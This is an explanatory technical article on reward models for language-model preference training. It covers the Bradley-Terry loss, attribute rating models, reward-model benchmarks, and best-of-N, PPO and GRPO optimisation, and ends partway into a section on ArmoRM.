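# Scalar and multi-dimensional reward models for training language models on preferences

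## Preference data, reward models and how they are used

A reward model is a neural network that scores or compares a language model's responses to a prompt in place of a human judge. Developers use reward models because training on preferences takes far more judgments than people can supply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is built around the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method in three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, then adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses score higher.

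Most reward models give each response one number. Others predict several ratings, compare responses as vectors, or weight a few shared scores differently for each user. All of them are trained on similar data and used in the same few procedures.

### One prompt, two responses

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test set for reward models, gives the example of a prompt about Schrödinger's cat with two responses. One correctly explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. The other is identical except that "entanglement" replaces "superposition", which makes it wrong.

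A judge can evaluate two responses to a prompt with a pairwise label or with ratings. For a pairwise label, the judge picks the better response, and the dataset stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. For ratings, the judge scores each response separately on several attributes. For example, the first response might get 4 out of 4 for correctness and the second 1, with equal scores for verbosity. Unlike a pairwise label, which records only which response won, ratings also show which attributes differ and by how much, but they require more work from the judge.

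Annotators usually see two responses and either mark a win, loss or tie or rate the strength of their preference on a graded scale, according to *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). Some projects ask for a ranking of four or more responses at once. Lambert notes that most developers then discard the extra information and keep only chosen-rejected pairs. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 such pairs. Meta used the strength of preference to train the reward model for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

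Attribute ratings are scarcer than pairwise labels. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the shortage to a trade-off between quality and scale. Human ratings are good but hard to collect in large numbers, while language models acting as judges produce many ratings of lower quality. Pairwise labels are also noisy. Lambert and colleagues report that accuracy on older preference test sets has a ceiling of between 60 and 70 per cent because annotators disagree. A reward model with a seemingly mediocre score on such data may therefore be close to the highest achievable accuracy.

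### Backbone and head

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. The pretrained part, or backbone, processes the prompt followed by the response and computes a vector for every token. The final layer's vector for the last token, known as the last hidden state, then goes to a small linear layer called the head. An ordinary language model would use that vector to predict the next token.

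A scalar reward model computes the last hidden state f(x, y) for prompt x and response y, then takes a weighted sum of its d entries, with learned weights, to get one score, r(x, y). A head with k outputs has d × k weights and produces k numbers from the same vector. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, d is 4,096, so a five-output head adds only about 20,000 weights. Zhang and colleagues attach a one-output head and a k-output head to a single backbone to get a preference score and a set of ratings in one pass.

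The important differences between reward models are in the training data and the loss, which shape both the backbone and the head. Models trained on pairwise labels usually use the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. Models trained on ratings usually use regression, which penalises the squared difference between predicted and recorded values. Generative reward models have no scoring head and instead produce a written verdict.

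### Three meanings of "multi-dimensional"

The word "multi-dimensional" covers three separate ideas in this literature, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

In an attribute model, each dimension is a named quality. Liu and colleagues define a multi-objective reward model as a function that returns K scores, each for one aspect of a response, such as correctness, readability or verbosity. A judge has rated responses on each aspect, so a reader can check any of the model's scores against those ratings. The two responses in the cat pair should get different scores for correctness and the same score for verbosity.

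A preference embedding model also gives each response a vector, but nobody has named the coordinates or rated responses on them. The model learns these latent coordinates from pairwise labels alone, and it can compute a preference only from two vectors together. Unlike a single score per response, this method can represent an intransitive preference, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Reward models can also use multiple dimensions to represent differences between users. For example, a physics teacher may want one sentence about Schrödinger's cat and a newcomer a full paragraph, and neither is wrong. A low-rank reward model builds each user's reward from a few shared directions, with weights specific to that user. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) as a benchmark that tests whether a reward model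 follows a particular user's criteria when the competing responses are of similar overall quality.

### Best-of-N, PPO and GRPO

Liu and colleagues add another response to the cat example, which repeats the wrong answer with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48, the short wrong answer 4.47 and the long wrong answer 4.66.

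Best-of-N selection samples N responses from the policy, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. It doesn't change the policy's weights, and it uses only the order of the scores. In this example, it returns the long wrong answer.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The usual objective, in the form that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give it, is

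maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and the expectation runs over responses that the policy writes. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets the price of moving. The objective has an exact solution: the best policy gives each response its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Take the cat scores. With β = 1, the long wrong answer gains about 20 per cent in probability relative to the correct one. With β = 0.1 it gains a factor of six. The size of a score gap matters here, as well as its direction.

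Developers cannot compute that solution directly for a language model, so they approach it by gradient steps. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) scores each finished response and subtracts a KL penalty at every token. A second network, the value model, predicts the remaining reward at each point in the response. The advantage measures how much more reward the sampled text received than the value model predicted. PPO makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely. It also clips the update, which removes the incentive to move far on a single batch.

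Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments) and computes each advantage from the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The KL penalty moves out of the reward and into the loss. For the three cat responses the advantages are about −0.65, −0.76 and +1.41, so the update discourages the correct answer and reinforces the long wrong one. Multiplying every score by a hundred would leave these advantages unchanged. Lambert points out that the division also inflates the advantages for prompts on which the responses score almost alike.

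Best-of-N also moves the output away from π₀, even though it trains nothing. Researchers commonly calculate the distance as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms and n for the number of samples. Four samples give 0.64, sixteen give 1.84, and it takes 405 to reach 5. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound and that the true value can be much lower. If a model has only two possible outputs, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close when the n samples are unlikely to contain repeats, which is the normal case for long free-text responses.

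### Proxy and gold reward

Each of these procedures favours outputs that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. The proxy reward is the learned score that the procedure optimises. The gold reward is a more trusted score used to check the result.

Human judgement would be the natural gold standard, but experiments need more of it than researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labels pairs of responses, smaller proxy models are trained on those labels, and the gold model then scores the policies optimised against the proxies. Overoptimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward, and they observed it with both best-of-N and PPO. In *Revisiting scaling laws for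 reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) showed that, in a simplified setting, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They confirmed the shape of this joint limit with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

A gold model can have the same biases as the proxy. If both give higher scores to long answers, the long, wrong response about the cat will count as an improvement on both.

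### Two senses of performance, and the benchmarks for each

A reward model can be judged by how accurately it predicts preferences it was not trained on, or by how good a policy it produces. Prediction accuracy depends only on which of two fixed responses gets the higher score, whereas policy training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Policy training also generates new responses, which shift towards those the reward model scores inaccurately.

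Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench to measure how well reward models predict preferences. Its core has 2,985 prompts covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected response, so random guessing scores 50 per cent. Parts of the benchmark soon became too easy, and several of the leading models in the original results already scored above 96 per cent on the chat section. Many of its pairs also match a strong language model's response with a weak one's, so a reward model can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to benchmarks of this type.

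RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors regardless of a response's style. In most domains, GPT-4o wrote both responses, and the rejected one contains a subtle error. Each response comes in a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. "Hard" accuracy covers the comparisons in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style. On these, even a state-of-the-art model scored only 46.6 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. One weakness of the benchmark is its heavy reliance on a single generator. Another is that it scores multi-objective models by comparing their outputs element by element, which gives no clear result when a response scores higher on correctness but lower on readability.

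AlpacaEval 2.0 evaluates a policy by having a language model compare its answers with a reference model's on 805 prompts. The main result is the length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons the policy wins after a statistical correction for response length. The correction does not remove the judge's other biases, and a good result may be due as much to the policy's starting point or the training method as to the reward model. In RewardBench's chat section, 290 of the 358 pairs come from AlpacaEval, as do the chat prompts in RM-Bench, so a correlation between these benchmarks and AlpacaEval results may partly reflect shared prompts.

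Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2* to fix several of these faults. About 70 per cent of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. In every section but one, the reward model must pick the single correct response out of four, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25 per cent. The exception, Ties, uses questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether a model's scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. Models score about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

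The same work offers the clearest evidence that the two senses of performance diverge. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 selection. Malik and colleagues then trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor policies, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Some high scorers did badly because their backbone came from a different model lineage than the policy. *R-Align* (2026) describes a starker case with two generative reward models that had comparable accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both training runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed. A single pair of models cannot show how common such failures are, but it does show that benchmark accuracy does not guarantee a good policy.

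By late 2026 no single benchmark had replaced the older ones. *RM-OPD* (2026), an October paper on training generative reward models, reports results on eight suites, which still include RewardBench and RM-Bench alongside RewardBench 2. Newer tests mostly cover particular gaps, such as *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long research reports. *Personalized RewardBench* compares its ranking of reward models with the quality of the policies they produce, and reports a rank correlation of 0.37 after PPO. This is higher than the 0.03 and 0.14 for the two alternatives its developers tried, but it leaves most of the ordering unexplained.

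## The Bradley-Terry model, with one score per response

The Bradley-Terry model connects a scalar reward model's scores to pairwise labels by turning the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons.

### From scores to a loss

In the original form, each item has a positive strength p, and A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Lambert derives the modern form by writing each strength as an exponential, p = exp(r), so that the score r can take any value. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) then gives

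P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Put another way, the log-odds of preferring A, log(P / (1 − P)), equal r(A) − r(B).

According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), this formula assumes that every response has one true score, and that each judge perceives that score with a personal error and picks whichever response seems better. If the difference between a judge's errors on the two responses follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. A normal distribution gives the older Thurstone model. Both models treat disagreement between judges as noise around a shared true score.

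Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the loss for one pair:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the predicted probability of the judge's choice is 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the judge had chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.17.

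In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for every response. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that uses the same formula to rank language models and had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. A reward model can still learn from so few comparisons per response because it computes all scores with the same weights, so a label on one pair also affects the scores of similar responses. Sun and colleagues proved that, with enough labels and a sufficiently smooth true reward, a network trained this way on fixed embeddings recovers the true score differences.

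### Which pairs drive learning

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap is

sigmoid(gap) − 1

The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude equal to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. Gradient descent raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected response's score in proportion to that probability.

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the judge's choice | Loss | Size of the gradient |
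|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing. Near-ties and mistakes do most of the work.

If several judges label the same pair and a share q of them prefer A, the average derivative is sigmoid(gap) − q. It reaches zero when the predicted probability equals q, so a 70 per cent preference leads to a gap of about 0.85. With only one label per pair, the derivative never reaches zero, because a wider gap always lowers the loss. Lambert notes that developers usually make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

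The gap is only part of the story, however, because training changes the network's weights and not the scores directly. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out the gradient for the weights. For the head, its size is exactly

(1 − sigmoid(gap)) × distance between the two last hidden states

For the backbone, a similar product gives an upper bound on the size of the update, under a smoothness assumption. A pair of nearly identical responses therefore produces a weak update even if the model ranks it wrongly. For example, a misranked pair with an error of 0.69 and a distance of 1 moves the head less than a correctly ranked pair with an error of 0.31 and a distance of 5. The two answers about Schrödinger's cat are likely to produce a weak update because they differ in only one word.

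Xie and colleagues found this pattern in RewardBench. Among pairs with nearly equal errors, gradients grew with distance, and the reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by its distance, measured relative to a running average. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone and 80,000 training pairs, NormBT raised accuracy on reasoning from 75.4 to 80.7 per cent and the overall average by 1.3 points. It did not solve the problem of subtle errors, since accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 29.5 to 32.5 per cent, still well below guessing.

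### What the labels leave undetermined

Add a constant c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x. The constant cancels:

(r(A) + c(x)) − (r(B) + c(x)) = r(A) − r(B)

Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the predicted probability that the first response is preferred. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give a probability of 0.69, as do scores of 1.2 and 0.4. Since each label compares two responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any prediction or the loss. A physics answer that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 1.

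The constant does not affect best-of-N selection, which compares responses to one prompt. GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean, and in the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. It matters to a developer who wants to keep every response above a fixed score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) objects that relative scores provide no reliable threshold for acceptable quality.

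Unlike their starting point, the scale of the scores affects predictions. Doubling both scores in the example widens the gap to 1.6 and raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.83.

Labels that compare responses to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues tested such labels in simulation and found that they produced better reward models than same-prompt labels, especially when responses to the same prompt were close in quality. Their judge was a reward model, which can score any two responses on one scale. People may find it much harder to compare responses to different prompts, such as a physics answer and a poem.

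### Why one score cannot represent a cycle

For any three responses, the log-odds around the cycle are

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

When the log-odds are summed around a cycle of any length, every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero whatever scores the network learns.

Suppose that 70 per cent of judges prefer A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C, and 70 per cent prefer C to A. Each preference has log-odds of log(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.85, and the three sum to about 2.54. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each log-odds is a difference between two scores, and the three differences must sum to zero, so no set of scores can reproduce these preferences.

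If each pair has the same number of labels, the best fit gives all three responses equal scores. A wins 70 per cent of the time against B and 30 per cent against C, so the gradient for A's score is zero when A's predicted probabilities of beating B and C sum to 1. Equal scores make every probability 0.5, which satisfies this condition for A and the matching conditions for B and C. The loss is convex in the scores, so this is the minimum, and it is unique apart from an added constant. The average loss is 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. A model that could predict 70 per cent for the more frequent winner of each pair would reach 0.61.

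Accuracy suffers less than the loss. The strict ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on two of the three pairs and fails only on C against A. Of the six possible rankings, three get two pairs right and the other three get one. A ranking can therefore do better than the flat scores on a benchmark that counts correct pairs, even though the flat scores fit the labels better.

Cycles can arise even if every judge is consistent. If three equal groups of judges rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of all the judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Sun and colleagues cite an argument by Rémi Munos and others that, with preferences like these, maximising a Bradley-Terry score can differ from producing responses that people prefer. Preference embedding models drop the requirement that the log-odds sum to zero.

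### What a label leaves out

A pairwise label does not record which quality decided the choice. Suppose a reward model computes its score as

r = w₁ × correct + w₂ × detailed

and that in every training pair the chosen response is both correct and detailed, while the rejected one is neither. The two weights receive identical gradients at every step. If they start equal, they stay equal, and the model then gives the same score to a short correct answer and a detailed wrong one. More pairs of the same kind would not help. The model needs pairs in which one response is correct and the other detailed, or some record of the judge's reason.

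A scalar reward model gives no reason for its score, so this kind of error is hard to see in a single prediction. Generative reward models write out their reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared those reasons with critiques written by people, and report that the model's critique was flawed in 20 to 30 per cent of correct predictions. In one of their examples, a person rejected an answer about the French Revolution for historical inaccuracies. The model also preferred the other answer, but for its structure, and its critique described both answers as factually correct.

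Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the labels, which allow only two verdicts, so a model can often be right for a bad reason. This seldom happened on mathematics problems with many possible answers. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters predicted preferences better when training also rewarded agreement with the human critiques than when it used labels alone. However, another language model judged whether the critiques matched, and the researchers checked that method on only 49 examples. The evidence also comes from generative models, although scalar models learn from the same kind of label.

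### Judges with opposite tastes

The same averaging applies to people. Suppose 60 per cent of judges are physics teachers, who prefer a one-sentence answer to a full paragraph 90 per cent of the time. The other 40 per cent are newcomers, who prefer the sentence only 10 per cent of the time. The share of labels in favour of the sentence is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The fitted score gap is log(0.58 / 0.42), or 0.32. A model trained only on the teachers' preferences would learn a gap of 2.20, and one trained only on the newcomers' would learn a gap of −2.20. The pooled model's prediction of 58 per cent matches neither group's preferences. Best-of-N selection between the two answers would give everyone the sentence.

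A gap of 0.32 would also result if every judge had the same mild preference for the sentence. The score doesn't show whether judges strongly disagree or are nearly indifferent, though a developer might want to respond differently in each case.

A single score can also fail to identify a compromise. If the two groups are equal in size and a medium-length answer is everyone's second choice, opposite preferences cancel in every pair. All three answers then get the same score, so the model doesn't favour the medium-length one, even though neither group ranks it last. The Bradley-Terry derivation assumes instead that judges' errors scatter around a shared score. Low-rank reward models address this disagreement between groups by learning separate weights for each user.

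### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used for ranking needs only what they call order consistency, not accurate probabilities. Order consistency means that whenever one response has a higher true reward than another, it also has a higher learned score. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward meets this condition, which is enough for best-of-N selection.

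Since nobody observes the true reward, they propose maximising agreement with the labels. They assume that judges are right at least half the time, and more often when the true rewards are further apart. They also prove a bound on how well such a model recovers the true order, but it is loose and requires very clean labels. For example, one setting of the bound requires a model to agree with 99.5 per cent of the labels and judges to be right about 97 per cent of the time on most pairs, yet it guarantees the correct order for at most 70 per cent of pairs. The experiments are better evidence for the approach than the bound is.

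An ordinary classifier can rank responses. Developers label each chosen response a win and each rejected one a loss, then train the classifier to predict wins from single responses rather than pairs. The log-odds of a win serve as the score. Because training doesn't need to process two responses together, developers can use methods such as decision trees.

Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments to compare the approaches. The responses came from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations, and the prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets. Existing reward models supplied between 5,000 and 40,000 labels, with simulated errors in 5 to 38 per cent of them. The researchers trained three kinds of model on fixed embeddings from Gemma 2B: a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same network as a classifier,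 and a classifier made of decision trees. Each trained model selected the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and the researchers measured the result using the existing reward model's score without added errors.

The classifiers generally selected better responses, and their advantage held as the number of labels varied. They also lost less performance as label errors increased, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong. Human annotators disagree often enough that many real datasets may exceed that error rate.

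These results provide little evidence about cycles or opposed groups. The simulated judge had a single score for each response and made errors according to the sigmoid formula that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The model therefore described the data correctly, yet it was still outperformed at higher error rates. The experiments also left the backbone unchanged, whereas developers normally train the whole reward model.

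Order consistency is a weaker justification for a reward model in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N, because the gaps between scores also affect the update. With GRPO, three responses scoring 0, 1 and 2 have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the scores are 0, 1 and 10, the order is the same but the advantages become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41. The update now pushes down the probability of the middle response, which previously had an advantage of zero. A classifier also cannot find the right order when none exists. In the 70 per cent cycle, every response wins half its comparisons, so the classifier also scores them equally.

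### Margins and distributions of scores

Some variants of the Bradley-Terry loss use more information than the binary label. The margin term that Meta used for Llama 2 subtracts a number m from the score gap:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

In Lambert's example, the chosen response is rated 5 and the rejected one 2, so m is 3. With a score gap of 0.8, the margin raises the size of the gradient from 0.31 to 0.90, so training pushes harder to widen the gap than it would under the ordinary loss.

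Xie and colleagues found no consistent benefit from margins. In their tests with backbones of 2 and 3 billion parameters, subtracting a margin lowered the RewardBench average by about one point. Multiplying the loss by the margin raised the average by 0.3 points for one backbone and lowered it by 0.4 for the other. They suggest that noise in the margin ratings may explain the lower scores.

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two responses. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. At each step, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to exp(r). With two responses, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Lambert notes that the Starling models used a loss based on this model.

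*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn independently for B. If ratings are continuous and every response has the same bell-like Gumbel distribution, only shifted up or down, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. A distribution whose shape isn't fixed can have two peaks when two groups of judges disagree, so it can distinguish a divisive response from a mediocre one.

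It can even represent some cycles. Suppose A's rating is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's 1, 6 or 8, and C's 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. But all three have a mean rating of 5, so a training procedure that uses only the mean would again score them equally.

The 32-billion-parameter version reportedly averaged 74.2 across four benchmarks, against 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model, but it scored lower on PPE Preference, a test of human preference (63.9 against 68.3). The two models also had different backbones, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of predicting a distribution.

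## Attribute models, which predict several ratings and then weight them

Attribute models predict several named ratings for each response, but best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning need one number. Developers must then decide how much weight to give each rating.

### Ratings from people and from GPT-4

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of human ratings covering 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Over 95 per cent of the prompts come from ChatGPT conversations that users shared online. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is the overall quality of the response, correctness covers factual accuracy and completeness, and coherence means clarity and consistency. The other two attributes describe style, so a higher rating is not necessarily better. Complexity ranges from language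 a child could follow to the language of an expert, and verbosity is the response's length relative to what the prompt calls for.

At least three annotators rated each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The researchers kept the three sets of ratings that agreed best and dropped prompts where those ratings still differed by more than two points. Across all checks, they and their contractor discarded about half of the annotations. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements most. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.47 in the first round to 0.79 in the published data.

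| Attribute | Agreement between annotators (kappa) | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.06 |

The low kappa for coherence may be partly due to a lack of variety in the ratings. The average rating was 3.64 out of 4, and kappa tends to be low when nearly all responses get the same rating.

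*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger dataset that used GPT-4 as the judge. It contains four responses to each of 63,967 prompts, with the responses drawn from a pool of 17 language models. The pool included strong and weak models from the same families, so that a family's writing style would not reveal the quality of a response. GPT-4 saw the four responses together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason.

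Three people compared 400 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback and three other test sets, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with each person 59.7 per cent of the time on average, while any two people agreed with each other 54.7 to 58.1 per cent of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 is about as noisy as one human judge. However, its biases affect the whole dataset, whereas averaging over several annotators removes some of their individual errors.

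### Cost and noise compared with pairwise labels

Every pair of responses in HelpSteer2 required at least 30 ratings, because at least three annotators rated both responses on five attributes. Three annotators choosing the better response would have made only three judgments. This helps explain why human rating datasets are small. By contrast, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has only pairwise labels, contains more than 160,000 comparisons. AI ratings avoid most of the labour, and UltraFeedback, which uses them, has about 12 times as many rated responses as HelpSteer2.

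The HelpSteer2 annotators also gave pairwise labels for the same responses, which makes it easier to compare the noise in ratings and pairwise labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released these labels, which range from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction and do not allow ties. Before any filtering, kappa for the pairwise labels was 0.49, close to the 0.47 for the first helpfulness ratings. After filtering, it was 0.88, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness. This doesn't show that pairwise labels are inherently cleaner, because the researchers had also removed the 22 per cent of pairs whose average preference was close to zero, which are the hardest to agree on.

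Pairwise labels also record some small differences that a five-point rating scale is too coarse to capture. About 27 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs have equal helpfulness ratings, but annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of these ties.

### Training on ratings

In the k-output head of an attribute model, each attribute i has its own weight vector wᵢ and, in most implementations, a constant bᵢ:

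predicted ratingᵢ = wᵢ · f(x, y) + bᵢ

The loss for one response is the squared error summed over the attributes:

loss = Σᵢ (predicted ratingᵢ − recorded ratingᵢ)²

Suppose the wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat has a recorded correctness of 1 and the model predicts 3. The error of 2 adds 4 to the squared-error loss, and the gradient pushes the prediction down even if the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, a case where the Bradley-Terry gradient would be close to zero.

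The squared error also removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores, because adding 100 to every prediction for a prompt would greatly increase the loss. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that a response rated 4 on one prompt is therefore better than a response rated 2 on another. This holds only to the extent that annotators apply the scale consistently across prompts.

A disadvantage of squared error is that it does not directly reward the right order. If two responses have ratings of 3 and 4, predictions of 3.6 and 3.5 rank them wrongly but give a loss of 0.61. Predictions of 2 and 5 rank them correctly but give a higher loss of 2.

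Regression also averages over judges, as the Bradley-Terry loss does. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean rating, so a response that half the judges rate 4 and the other half rate 0 gets a 2, the same as one that every judge rates 2. In HelpSteer2, the filter on helpfulness removes most such cases before training. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement may come from personal preference rather than mistakes.

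If developers train the backbone along with the head, errors on every attribute affect the last hidden state. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that predicting verbosity explicitly helps a model separate length from quality. For this to work, the data must contain short good answers and long bad ones. HelpSteer2 probably has plenty of both, since the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is 0.06.

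### From several ratings to one score

Combining several scores into one number is called scalarisation, and the simplest method is to take the mean. Cui and colleagues averaged GPT-4's four attribute ratings for each response, turned the averages into chosen-rejected pairs and trained UltraRM on them, together with other pairwise data. UltraRM is therefore a scalar reward model, although its labels began as attribute ratings. It predicted human preferences with an average accuracy of 71.0 per cent across four datasets, against 69.9 per cent for a version that used a single overall rating from GPT-4. The gain may not come from rating attributes separately, because GPT-4 saw all four responses together when it rated the attributes but only one at a time when it gave the overall rating.

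Averaging the ratings is reasonable for UltraFeedback, where a higher rating is better on every aspect. With HelpSteer2's attributes, it would reward answers for being long and complicated. An example from the HelpSteer2 annotation guidelines shows this. The prompt gives a paragraph about a song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. One response is "No", and the other says the same in a full sentence. The last two columns use equal weights and the weights that Wang, Dong and colleagues found by search for their 70-billion-parameter model.

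| Attribute | Rating of "No" | Rating of the full sentence | Equal weights | Searched weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.40 |
| **Weighted sum for "No"** | | | **2.4** | **7.6** |
| **Weighted sum for the full sentence** | | | **2.8** | **6.7** |

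With equal weights the full sentence wins, even though annotators found it less helpful. With the searched weights "No" wins. Correctness and coherence are equal and cancel, so the difference between the two scores is

helpfulness weight − complexity weight − 2 × verbosity weight

"No" scores higher whenever this is positive. Raising the verbosity weight from −0.4 to 0.1, with the other weights unchanged, would make the full sentence score higher again.

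A developer can find fixed weights by trying many combinations and keeping the one that ranks the most validation pairs correctly. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, did this for attribute models built on 40 different backbones. They trained each model on HelpSteer2's ratings, then searched a grid of weights in steps of 0.05, including negative values, using pairs from the validation set of HelpSteer2-Preference. The search takes little compute because the predicted ratings stay the same and only the weighted sums change.

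A negative weight on verbosity can offset a preference for length that remains in the other predicted ratings. But a fixed weight applies to every prompt, so a detailed answer to a newcomer's question about Schrödinger's cat would be penalized as much as an equally verbose answer to a yes-or-no question. A gate avoids this by computing the weights from the prompt.

### ArmoRM, with 19 objectives and a gate

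*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, an attribute model with a gate. ArmoRM starts from a Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B and keeps that model's backbone frozen.

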